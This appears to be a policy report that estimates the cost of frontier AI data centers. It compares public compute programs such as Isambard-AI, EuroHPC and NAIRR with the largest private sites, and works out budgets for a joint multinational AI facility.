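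Company disclosures allow a further check. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two sets of loans behind computing capacity for Anthropic. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, and five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of IT capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The building loans are a little below Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt, as one would expect if the developers also put in their own money. The TPU loans are well above its $26 billion per gigawatt, but the size of the gap depends on how far the capacity exceeds 1 gigawatt. At 1.3 gigawatts, they would come to about $26.5 billion per gigawatt.

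Building costs also vary widely by site. The loans range from $7.7 billion per gigawatt at Abernathy to $13.3 billion at River Bend, so an average could be badly wrong for any one site.

The estimates may be too low for a facility ordered now. Epoch AI uses a constant price per watt because it found almost no trend in chip cost per watt, but Nvidia's figures rise with each generation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia’s quarter* (2026), the company puts its potential revenue per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion for the H100's generation, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for its next generation, Vera Rubin. The Blackwell figure is close to Epoch AI's $26 billion. A gigawatt of IT power using Vera Rubin would cost about $52 billion, made up of $40 billion for equipment and $12 billion for construction.

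That would also explain why Nvidia's 2025 estimate of $50–60 billion per gigawatt was so far above Bernstein's. Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was already thinking of later chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in describing a large market, but most buyers pay its prices. Each new generation of chips does more work per watt, so a site's price per gigawatt can rise while the price of computing falls. Memory prices are putting upward pressure on the price of computing, and Nvidia expects them to rise further in 2027.

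### How fast the record grows

The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold each year, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 was the largest site in September 2024, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times as many.

The rate comes from only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data within their likely errors, 90% of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

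Pilz and colleagues had found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled more slowly, every nine months, between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, which multiplies to about 2.6-fold. That is within Epoch AI's range, so growth has not necessarily sped up. They also found that hardware costs grew 1.9-fold a year, and ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports their projection that a single system could cost $200 billion within a few years.

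Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because chips become more efficient. The IT power of the largest site has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. If the price per watt stays flat, the cost of the largest site grows at the same rate. If Nvidia's prices per gigawatt rise as the company expects, the cost will grow faster.

Growth is likely to be uneven. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids to reach about 3.5 million H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion about 3.7 million around the end of 2027. Its forecasts have been fairly accurate so far. In November 2025, it predicted that Colossus 2 would lead in 2026 with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is within about 5% of Epoch AI's current estimate.

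### Four costs that are easy to confuse

A headline about the "cost of frontier AI" may refer to any of four amounts, which differ by a factor of several hundred.

| Cost | What it pays for | Figure for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A site | chips, network, building and power connection | $31–47 billion for each of the three largest |
| One training run | use of chips for weeks or months | no reliable public figure; about $2 billion in the example below |
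| A developer's yearly computing bill | all training, experiments and service to users | no full-year figure yet; about $8 billion a year for one Anthropic lease, once complete |
| Cloud companies' capital spending | everything they build or buy in a year | over $800 billion for five companies (projected) |

**A training run uses a site for only part of its life.** Suppose a developer took over all of Abilene for 100 days and the site's cost were spread over five years:

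$31.2 billion ÷ 5 × (100 ÷ 365) ≈ $1.7 billion

Electricity at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $170 million, for a total of roughly $1.9 billion, or 6% of the site's cost. Renting the same capacity at October's market price of $2.74 per H100-hour would cost $6.7 billion before any discount. Neither amount includes staff, failed attempts or the smaller experiments that come before a large run.

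The example also assumes that one training run fills one site, which may not be true. Companies also use these data centers for experiments and for running finished models, and three companies share Colossus 2. Average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center, whether or not a network joins them, so the largest site may contain several separate clusters.

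Conversely, one training run can use several sites. According to Epoch AI, this is uncommon, but developers have done it below the frontier scale. Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, is spread over three states. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Anthropic's models were running on a million of the project's chips by October 2025, twice as many as Amazon had in Indiana.

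**A developer's yearly computing bill covers every site it uses.** A February 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that computing accounts for most of AI companies' expenses. For example, Anthropic's TPU lease payments would come to $8.2 billion a year if they repaid the whole $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest. That excludes the data centers, their electricity, and what Anthropic pays other suppliers. The 2026 payments will be smaller because the lenders are releasing the money in stages as the equipment arrives.

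**Technology companies' capital spending covers far more than one site.** Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. The projected $800 billion for 2026 would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. That sum equals the cost of about 17 sites like Colossus 2, but it also covers ordinary cloud servers, Amazon's warehouses and buildings that will open in later years.

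Adding capital spending to developers' computing bills would count much of the same equipment twice. At Abilene, for example, Oracle buys the chips and OpenAI pays to use them. The five-company total also leaves out some frontier sites, including the largest, because SpaceXAI isn't one of the five.

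## How far the public programs fall short of the frontier

Colossus 2, the largest known site, has about 270 times the computing capacity of Isambard-AI and cost about 170 times as much. It cost about $47 billion and has about 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of IT power. A gap of 100 in the table means that Colossus 2 is 100 times as large.

| Program | Capital cost | Cost gap | H100-equivalents | Computing gap | IT power | Power gap |
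|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Isambard-AI | $281 million | 170 | 5,448 | 270 | 4.7 MW | 270 |
| EuroHPC: IT4LIA | $334 million | 140 | 20,000 | 74 | 11 MW | 110 |
| US: NAIRR plan | $1,020 million | 46 | 5,000–6,500 | 230–300 | 28–36 MW | 35–45 |
| Canada: public supercomputer | $270–440 million | 110–180 | 7,000–27,000 | 55–200 | 4–14 MW | 90–320 |
| India: all rented chips | | | 51,000 | 29 | | |

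Only the British row describes a finished machine. IT4LIA is the largest of EuroHPC's new AI factory machines with a known chip count. The Canadian ranges come from the earlier estimates of what C$890 million could buy. The power figures for both assume 1.5 kilowatts per chip, minus a tenth for cooling. The American row assumes 440 watts per V100, including its share of the server's power. India rents its chips, so it has no capital cost.

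The American and Indian rows understate the gap for a large training run, because each combines many separate providers. Yotta, India's largest provider, has about 27,000 H100-equivalents. Even if all of that capacity were at one site, Colossus 2 would be 55 times as large. Colossus 2 has about 18 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI, the four EuroHPC machines with known chip counts, and India's entire pool.

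Private companies in Europe are also far behind the frontier. Winer (2026), in *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI*, added up the capacity in a public list of AI data centers and found about 1,074 megawatts in the 27 EU countries by the end of 2026, less than Colossus 2 alone.

### Why the three gaps differ

The gaps in cost and computing would be equal if every buyer paid the same for an H100-equivalent. They don't, so:

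computing gap = cost gap × (program's cost per H100-equivalent ÷ Colossus 2's cost per H100-equivalent)

Colossus 2 cost about $31,900 per H100-equivalent. Isambard-AI, with its older chips and VAT, cost $51,600. The formula then gives:

167 × ($51,600 ÷ $31,900) ≈ 270

IT4LIA's computing gap, by contrast, is about half its cost gap, because it costs only about $16,500 per H100-equivalent. Part of the difference comes from accounting, since the European price leaves out the building. Colossus 2's servers and networks alone would cost about $32 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate, or $22,000 per H100-equivalent. On that basis, IT4LIA's cost gap falls from 140 to 97, still more than its computing gap. A public buyer evidently doesn't have to pay more for computing than a frontier company does, although the cost of Colossus 2 is only a rough estimate.

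The power gap depends on how much electricity the chips use per unit of computing. Colossus 2's Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast as Isambard-AI's and, counting each chip's share of the other equipment, draw about 2.5 times as much power, so Isambard-AI's gap is the same in power as in computing. IT4LIA's two gaps differ only because its chips are assumed to draw 1.5 kilowatts each. If they drew as much as Colossus 2's, IT4LIA would need 17 megawatts and its power gap would be about 73, the same as its computing gap.

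The NAIRR plan has the most unusual combination of gaps, about 40-fold in power and more than 200-fold in computing. The computing gap is larger because V100s use six to seven times as much electricity as Blackwell chips for the same work. At the average price in the four EuroHPC contracts, the plan's $1.02 billion for equipment would now buy about 51,000 H100-equivalents, which would reduce the computing gap to 29-fold.

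Europe's larger plans would narrow the gap but not close it. The European think tank interface describes AI factories with up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each and gigafactories with at least 100,000. Colossus 2 is already 59 times as large as the largest such AI factory and 15 times as large as the smallest such gigafactory. EuroHPC counts "advanced chips" rather than H100-equivalents, and if those chips are Blackwells, the ratios fall to 24 and 6.

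### The gap in training time

Dividing one machine's size by another's doesn't show which models a public machine could train. For that, one needs the number of operations it performs in a day. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, Isambard-AI manages:

5,448 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ operations per day

A run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations then takes about 107 days, and one of 5 × 10²⁶ takes more than seven years. The next table applies the same calculation to specific models. The operation counts for Qwen2.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 come from Epoch AI, and the one for Grok 4 from Epoch AI's summary of its research.

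| Model | Training operations | Isambard-AI | IT4LIA | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2 days | 11 hours | 9 minutes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 6 weeks | 12 days | 4 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 113 days | 31 days | 10 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 years | 7 months | 3 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7.4 years | 2 years | 10 days |
| Assumed largest run of 2026 | 10²⁷ | 15 years | 4 years | 20 days |

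The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI puts the likely range at 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. All the times assume that one team has the whole machine and that nothing goes wrong. Training at 8 bits could cut the times by up to half.

The last row is an estimate because companies rarely publish how much computing they use. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, though larger ones have almost certainly followed. Amazon's New Carlisle site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in the fall of 2025. Running two thirds of them for 90 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilization would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations. If the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would reach 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations by July 2026. The table uses 10²⁷, so it may understate how far the public machines fall short.

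GPT-4 is roughly the largest of these models that Isambard-AI could train in a reasonable time. Isambard-AI would need slightly longer than the 90 to 100 days that the original run took, according to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. At that rate, it could do three runs a year. Lee calculated in December 2025 that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, then the largest data center, could do 23 such runs a month.

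Nobody would start a seven-year training run, because chips and training methods improve so quickly that a team starting a few years later would finish first. Epoch AI uses this reasoning to estimate the longest run worth doing. Isambard-AI's grant would also end before a seven-year run did.

The way programs divide up their machines further limits training. The largest award in Britain's open calls, a million chip-hours, allows about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, four to five times what GPT-3's training took. A GPT-4-sized run would need about 15 of these awards, but Sarvam's allocation in India was large enough for one.

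### Could Isambard-AI train a latest-generation model in a few weeks?

At the launch in July 2025, Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol center, told the technology news site TechInformed that Britain could now train "something like GPT" from scratch. "A latest-generation model would take us a few weeks," he said.

The remark was wrong as a statement about the frontier. In three to six weeks, Isambard-AI can perform about 4–8 × 10²⁴ operations at 16 bits, or up to 1.6 × 10²⁵ if the whole run uses 8 bits and goes twice as fast. Even the highest figure is less than the compute used to train GPT-4, which was more than two years old when Isambard-AI launched. Training Grok 4, which came out in the same month as the launch, would have taken more than 360 weeks on Isambard-AI.

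The "latest-generation" claim holds up better for smaller models. Isambard-AI could train Qwen2.5 72B, a strong 2024 model with freely downloadable parameters, in six weeks, and a model the size of GPT-3 in two days. The phrase is therefore accurate if it means a good recent model of moderate size. But a finance ministry could easily take it to mean the best models in the world, so someone presenting a joint facility to ministers should name the model and the number of operations.

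### How the gap grows

A public machine stays the same size for years while frontier sites grow, as has already happened with Isambard-AI. The sizes given below for the largest site come from Epoch AI.

| Date | Isambard-AI | Largest site, H100-equivalents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | due in full under the grant terms | 100,000 | 18 |
| July 2025 | launch | 300,000 | 55 |
| November 2026 | in service | 1,475,000 | 270 |

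The ten-month delay tripled the gap before the machine had any regular users, and the gap has since grown another fivefold.

If the record keeps doubling every seven months, it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(months ÷ 7)

The record for the largest site would grow by a factor of about 11 over a two-year procurement and 380 over a five-year service life. A joint facility that matched the largest site when its members approved the design would open at one eleventh of the record and fall to roughly one four-thousandth five years later.

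The five-year figure is very sensitive to the growth rate. The first and last rows below are the two ends of Epoch AI's range.

| Growth of the largest site | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold a year | 5 | 64 |
| doubling every nine months, as Pilz and colleagues found | 6 | 100 |
| doubling every seven months | 11 | 380 |
| 5.1-fold a year | 26 | 3,500 |

Britain's plan to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030 looks modest compared with the frontier, which would grow twentyfold in two and a half years if it doubled every seven months.

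### What could break the trend

Money is the most likely limit on this growth. The power of the largest site has grown 2.3-fold a year, and five more years at that rate would take it from Colossus 2's 1,246 megawatts to about 80 gigawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that site would cost $3 trillion, nearly four times what the five largest cloud companies together expect to invest in 2026. The 380-fold figure is therefore an extrapolation of the trend and shouldn't be used as a forecast in planning. The elevenfold growth over two years is more believable, although it would still require a site of about 6.6 gigawatts, and the largest site in Epoch AI's database has a planned capacity of less than 2.3 gigawatts.

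Chip supply is another constraint. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than the 3.3-fold annual growth of the largest site. At those rates, the site's size relative to a quarter's chip sales would quadruple in five years. This is possible, but other buyers would get a smaller share of the chips.

Training runs may also stop getting longer, which Epoch AI thinks could slow the growth in training compute after 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of that growth since 2018. Developers could respond by using more chips or by spreading a run over several sites. If they used several sites, the record for a single site might stop rising while runs kept growing, and the gaps in this section would understate how far the public programs are behind.

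The pause that Epoch AI forecast until the second half of 2027 may not happen. According to Winer, Elon Musk wrote on December 6, 2026, that Colossus 2 would roughly double in size within about 30 days. Musk did not list the buildings involved, and a chart in the same article shows that Epoch AI projected growth of only 43%, to 1,776 megawatts, for early 2027. If Musk is right, Colossus 2 will have over 500 times the power capacity of Isambard-AI by early January.

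A slowdown in frontier growth would be of limited help to a joint facility. Even if the largest site never grew again, it would still be 270 times as large as Isambard-AI.

### The case for frontier-scale public machines

Whether this gap matters depends on the research. Some questions concern the training of the largest models, such as when a dangerous ability first appears during a run or how different data would have changed the result. Answering them directly requires training such a model more than once, with full control over the process. A researcher who studies a company's finished model sees only what the company allows.

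Companies developed all 33 models on Epoch AI's list of those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which runs to about mid-2025. On current trends, Epoch AI projects around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Isambard-AI would need a year and a half to train the smallest of these models.

A public program would also need more computing power than one final training run requires. The largest developers use a lot of computing power for experiments that compare training recipes, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a developer needs to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a large run. A public team that skipped these experiments would risk its whole allocation on an untested recipe.

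The other argument is independence. McIntosh-Smith told TechInformed that most of the computing behind generative AI had been overseas, and Pilz and colleagues describe the roles of Britain, Germany and Japan in AI supercomputing as marginal. They add that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many systems are available remotely. A government can rent computing power, but it can't stop the owner from raising the price or cutting off access.

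A small public machine already provides some independence. The BritLLM team, which is building a language model for Britain, can now train full-scale versions where it previously had to scale down. Others are using Isambard-AI to train models that cover Welsh, Gaelic and Cornish, according to the University of Bristol. A commercial developer has little reason to prioritize Cornish. In India, Sarvam has trained models with up to 105 billion parameters. None of these projects needed a frontier cluster.

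### What researchers can do without one

Size is a poor measure of what a model can do. Transformer reports that Grok 4 used more training data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used less than a third as much computing as Grok 4. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements that other companies had made. This is only partly encouraging for a public facility, because companies keep many of those improvements secret.

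Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model of a given quality also falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Even at the low end, a machine of fixed size can do nine times as much work at the same level of capability as it could a year earlier. This makes an old machine more useful but doesn't bring it closer to the frontier, because the frontier companies benefit as well.

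Open-weight models probably do the most to reduce the importance of the gap. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that they trailed closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. By comparison, a 270-fold gap in computing power is about eight doublings, or almost five years at the current pace. In cybersecurity, a research group that downloads a model can therefore work much closer to the frontier than one that trains its own, though the lag may be longer in other areas.

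Running a trillion-parameter model takes a tiny part of a public machine such as Isambard-AI. At 8 bits per parameter, the model occupies about 1,000 gigabytes. The University of Bristol lists about 864 gigabytes of memory per node, so two of Isambard-AI's 1,362 nodes could hold it. Training the model further takes several times more memory, but that is still a small share of the machine.

The work on Isambard-AI supports this. The AI Security Institute's data poisoning study, described earlier, produced a result relevant to the largest models without a frontier-scale run. TechInformed reports that a team studying the placenta has an allocation of 13,000 hours to train a model that marks structures in 3D images. If those are chip-hours, the whole machine could do that much work in under two and a half hours. For Jon Lees, who studies how about 200 human proteins interact, the relevant comparison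 was with his home GPU rather than Colossus 2. He said that a calculation lasting 30 to 50 years on that GPU would take a day on Isambard-AI. That is plausible if he had the entire machine, since its 5,448 chips do about 15 chip-years of work in a day and each is probably a few times as fast as a home GPU.

The same is true of most of the projects on record, which range from spotting sick cows on camera to modeling air pollution to the nearest square meter. But as with the NAIRR's past users, the list leaves out any project that needed 500,000 chips, because everything on it ran on a 5,000-chip machine.

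Open-weight models let outside safety researchers test attacks and defenses, or study the internals of a capable model, for a modest sum. But this depends on companies continuing to release them, and the leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber ranking comes from one Chinese developer, Z.ai. If such releases stopped, a facility the size of Isambard-AI could keep studying the models it had already downloaded, but it could not train a substitute for the next generation of models.

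## Using the figures to size a joint facility

The budget for a joint facility depends mostly on its purpose. Ten governments could pay $10 million a year each for a machine that serves thousands of researchers, or more than $900 million a year each for a site that could train a frontier model. A planner can get from a purpose to a budget in five steps:

1. Fix the purpose.
2. Work out how much computing it needs.
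3. Choose the existing program or site that is closest in kind.
4. Scale its cost to the size needed, at current chip prices.
5. Add and subtract whatever differs, such as tighter security or a free site.

| Purpose | What to count | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Shared research access | users, and the chip-hours each one needs | Isambard-AI for use per person, EuroHPC's contracts for prices |
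| Safety research and model evaluation | copies of a model that must run at once | EuroHPC's smaller machines |
| Frontier training | operations in the largest training run | the cost of frontier sites per gigawatt |

### Shared research access

For ordinary research, the number of users determines the size:

chips = users × chip-hours per user per year ÷ (8,760 × occupancy)

Isambard-AI had about 4,000 users in its first year, so at 80% occupancy it could give each of them about 9,500 chip-hours a year. If ten countries expected 20,000 users in total, giving each user the same amount would take 190 million chip-hours a year, or about 27,000 H100s at the same occupancy. About 11,000 Blackwell chips would do the same work and cost about $550 million at the average EuroHPC price, or about $680 million with five years of electricity.

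Scaling by cost per user gives much higher estimates. Isambard-AI's lifetime cost per user would imply $1.9 billion for 20,000 people, and the NAIRR Task Force's rate would imply $1.1 billion over six years. Both rates are based on old chip prices, so it is safer to carry over the hours per user and cost them at current prices.

The cost of user support has to be added. Bristol has about 35 staff for its 4,000 users, so 20,000 users would need around 175. At Bristol's pay levels, they would cost about $90 million over five years.

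The plan should also reserve a block of time for the few projects that need thousands of chips at once. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, estimates that a usable model well below the frontier would cost $8–14 million to train on H100s and $19–32 million on older A100s. Training one such model on H100s for each of ten members would add $80–140 million.

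### Safety research and model evaluation

Testing a finished model doesn't take many chips, but they need plenty of memory. Eight of Isambard-AI's chips can hold a model with a trillion parameters, so running 100 copies in parallel, enough for a large set of tests, would occupy 800 chips. If 20 teams were also retraining such a model, with 40 chips each, they would need another 800. At 80% occupancy, the facility would need 2,000 chips. Based on the straight line through EuroHPC's contracts, these would cost about €84 million, or just under $100 million, excluding buildings and staff.

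These team numbers are only an illustration, and some safety work needs more computing. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues argue that further progress in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, seems to require a lot of it.

A joint facility can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. Testing a closed model on the developer's machines costs the joint body almost nothing in hardware, and the weights (the model's parameters) never leave the company. But the developer then controls the access and may be able to see the tests. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) expects independent evaluators to need structured access to a model, and perhaps the weights themselves.

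A company has good reason to refuse to hand over the weights of a closed model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site designed for this problem, with strictly separated systems and one-way data links, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build it. It makes sense for most joint bodies to test closed models at the developer's site and open-weight models at their own. A secure site is worth its extra cost only if members want to examine closed weights without the developer present.

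### Frontier training

National figures don't scale to frontier training. None of the five programs has had to build a site of hundreds of megawatts, and most of their prices leave out the building and the grid connection. The starting point is the training run:

H100-equivalents = operations ÷ (989 × 10¹² × utilization × seconds)

A run of 10²⁷ operations, the size assumed earlier for the largest run of 2026, would need about 293,000 H100-equivalents, or about 117,000 Blackwell chips, for 100 days at 40% utilization. A gigawatt of Blackwell chips could finish it in 25 days, leaving the rest of the year for experiments and further runs.

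Frontier training runs would need more compute by the time the site opened. If the largest runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they will be 16 to 25 times as large in two years, and one of them would take more than a year on the same gigawatt of capacity. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of public systems only 1.9-fold. A plan for frontier training therefore needs a budget for expansion from the start. Without one, the facility would be training models some way behind the frontier.

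### What to add and subtract

**Security.** Protection against the best-equipped states is the hardest requirement to price. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out requirements for Security Level 5, which could plausibly stop even a top-priority operation by the most capable of these attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, closing the present gaps would take substantial spending on hardware, software, staff and the protection of buildings. The national programs offer little guidance on this cost because most of their machines serve open research. Canada has up to C$95 million for a secure facility, but that figure comes without a chip count. The budgets below add 10% (range 0–30%) to the capital cost of the two larger sites for security. These percentages are placeholders and are not based on measured costs.

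**The host's site and power.** *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) suggests that countries hosting a joint laboratory's computers could finance their own infrastructure. This could spare the other members a large part of the bill, since buildings and utilities make up 32% of capital cost in Epoch AI's model and 27% in the budget by Juijn and colleagues. The total cost doesn't fall, and the host may ask for more computing time in return. Epoch AI bases its construction figure on major US markets, so a host elsewhere needs a local estimate.

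Electricity prices also matter a great deal at this scale. Power for a gigawatt site running at 80% of capacity would cost about $500 million a year at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and $1.26 billion at 15 cents. Belfield names Canada, France and Scandinavia as places with low industrial prices and plenty of generating capacity.

**Export licenses.** Most advanced AI chips come from American companies, so a joint facility outside the United States depends on American export policy. The main cost is delay. If a finished $12 billion site waited six months for its chips, interest at 4% a year would cost $240 million, and the largest frontier site would nearly double in the meantime. The budgets exclude this cost because the length of a delay is a guess. License conditions may also depend on who uses the machine, so members should agree on who will use it before they order the chips.

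Governments that pay for a joint project often want part of the work done in their own countries. At Airbus, Britain builds the wings and Germany the fuselage, according to *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that a joint AI company should avoid permanent national quotas, because politically driven projects can become commercially inefficient.

EuroHPC's contracts give a rough idea of the cost if each member has its own machine. The machines in Stuttgart and Luxembourg, with about 900 to 1,000 chips each, cost 76% and 119% more per chip than the 8,000-chip machine in Bologna. Some of that gap has other causes, but even half of it would be a high price for having a machine in every country. None of those national machines could do a large training run, either.

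**Staff.** A research laboratory has a much larger wage bill than a computing center. Juijn and colleagues budget €1.5 billion a year for 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 each, because their institution would develop its own models and compete with companies for researchers. A facility that only runs machines and helps users needs far fewer people and can pay them ordinary salaries. Hiring them can still be difficult. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that EuroHPC, which has struggled to recruit, chose restrictive employment conditions that its legal form didn't require.

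**Replacement chips.** Petropoulos and colleagues give AI chips an average life of four years, near the middle of Epoch AI's range of three to six. Replacing a gigawatt site's $26 billion of servers and networks every four years costs an average of $6.5 billion a year, at least five times the electricity bill. A three-year budget leaves out this cost. The original CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, asks its members to commit for at least seven years, which would be long enough to include one replacement.

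**Bulk discounts.** A large buyer can spread fixed costs over more chips, as the Bologna contract shows. It is less clear whether the chips themselves get cheaper. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a price of about $30,000 for an H100 bought in small numbers, while Nvidia's average price was about $25,000. The gap of around 17% could reflect a volume discount or just different dates. *GATE* also assumes that very large investments raise the cost of computing for everyone, because chip factories can't expand quickly. The budgets include no separate discount.

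### Three budgets

All three budgets assume Blackwell chips, except in the high case for the gigawatt site, which uses Nvidia's price for its next generation. The budgets also assume that each chip draws 2.15 kilowatts of IT power, as at Colossus 2, and that the sites have a PUE of 1.2, run at 80% of capacity and last five years. The purchase price is assumed to include hardware maintenance, as in EuroHPC's contracts. This assumption probably understates the cost of the two larger sites.

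| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment per chip, machine of Isambard-AI's size | $41,700 | $50,900 | $91,300 |
| Equipment per chip, 100,000 chips | $41,700 | $56,000 | $72,000 |
| Equipment for one gigawatt | $26 billion | $26 billion | $40 billion |
| Building, land and utilities per megawatt | $7.7 million | $12 million | $15.5 million |
| Extra security, two larger sites only | none | 10% of capital | 30% of capital |
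| Electricity per kilowatt-hour | 6 cents | 10 cents | 15 cents |
| Staff at the three sites, at $150,000 each | 25, 150, 500 | 50, 300, 1,000 | 100, 600, 2,000 |

The equipment and building prices come from the EuroHPC contracts and frontier cost estimates discussed earlier. The staff numbers are assumptions. For the site with 100,000 chips, the middle case works out like this:

equipment: 100,000 × $56,000 = $5.6 billion

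building, land and utilities: 215 MW × $12 million ≈ $2.6 billion

extra security: 10% × $8.2 billion ≈ $0.8 billion

electricity and staff: 5 × $0.23 billion ≈ $1.1 billion

five-year total ≈ $10.1 billion

Ten members paying equal shares would each owe about $200 million a year, a fiftieth of this amount. The next table gives the middle case for each site, with the low and high cases in brackets.

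| | Isambard-AI's size | 100,000 chips | One gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5,448 | 100,000 | about 465,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 13,600 | 250,000 | 1.2 million |
| IT power | 12 MW | 215 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Capital cost | $420 million (320–680) | $9.0 billion (5.8–13.7) | $42 billion (34–72) |
| Operating cost per year | $17 million (10–30) | $230 million (130–360) | $1.0 billion (0.6–1.6) |
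| Five-year total | $505 million (365–830) | $10.1 billion (6.5–15.5) | $47 billion (37–80) |
| Yearly payment per member | $10 million (7–17) | $200 million (130–310) | $935 million (730–1,600) |

The chip counts and computing power are for the middle case. The true cost is more likely to be near the middle than at either end, because the low case combines every favorable assumption and the high case every unfavorable one.

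The yearly payment for the gigawatt would rise from $935 million to about $1.14 billion if the chips lasted only four years. If the host paid the $12 billion for the site, each equal share of the remaining cost would fall to about $695 million, but the host would pay $3.1 billion a year in all. From the sixth year, members would have to replace the chips but not the building, and the payment would be around $620 million if prices did not change.

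Equal yearly payments would also come too late, because most of the capital is due before the site opens. Borrowing it at 4% and repaying it over five years would add about 12% to the capital cost, or roughly $100 million a year for each member of the gigawatt project.

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, describes a possible way to borrow. Donor governments sign binding pledges to a vaccine fund for 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges so that the fund gets the money early. The report suggests that similar bonds would suit data centers. They would suit the buildings, but members who financed chips this way would still be paying for them long after the chips were scrapped.

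### How published proposals compare

The most detailed costing of a joint laboratory is the one by Juijn and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that Europe would need 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to be competitive by 2026. At two GPUs per superchip, this is 400,000 chips. The capital cost is €24.5 billion and the three-year total €31.5 billion:

- €13 billion for the superchips, at €65,000 each
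- €5 billion for the networks between them
- €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure
- €4.5 billion for staff
- €1.5 billion for energy
- €1 billion for other operations.

The proposal's capital cost converts to about $28 billion. Epoch AI's rate gives $33 billion for the same number of chips, so the estimate is still fairly close. The power estimate is less accurate, since the proposal allows 470 megawatts and the chips would need 860 at Colossus 2's power use per chip. At the proposal's rate of €14 million per megawatt, the missing 390 megawatts would add about €5.5 billion.

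Two smaller items don't follow from the stated assumptions either. Networks at 43% of the chip price should cost €5.6 billion instead of €5 billion. For energy, the assumptions give:

470 MW × 1.25 × 0.8 × 26,280 hours × €0.07 per kWh ≈ €0.9 billion

That is €0.6 billion less than the budget shows, so the two differences cancel out.

Extrapolating from past trends has worked much less well. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of mid-sized powers. They started with the $3 billion hardware cost of a leading cluster in 2025 and assumed it would grow 1.9-fold a year, which gives $5.7 billion for 2026 and $20.6 billion for 2028. The servers and networks at Colossus 2 have already cost around $32 billion. One reason for the difference is that a site can contain several clusters, but a government that had budgeted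 $5.7 billion to match the leader would have had less than a fifth of the money it needed. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method has significant limitations, and cite other forecasts of up to $100 billion or more for 2028.

They also count on five EU gigafactories for part of the pooled capacity by 2027, but under EuroHPC's current schedule the sites may not open until 2028.

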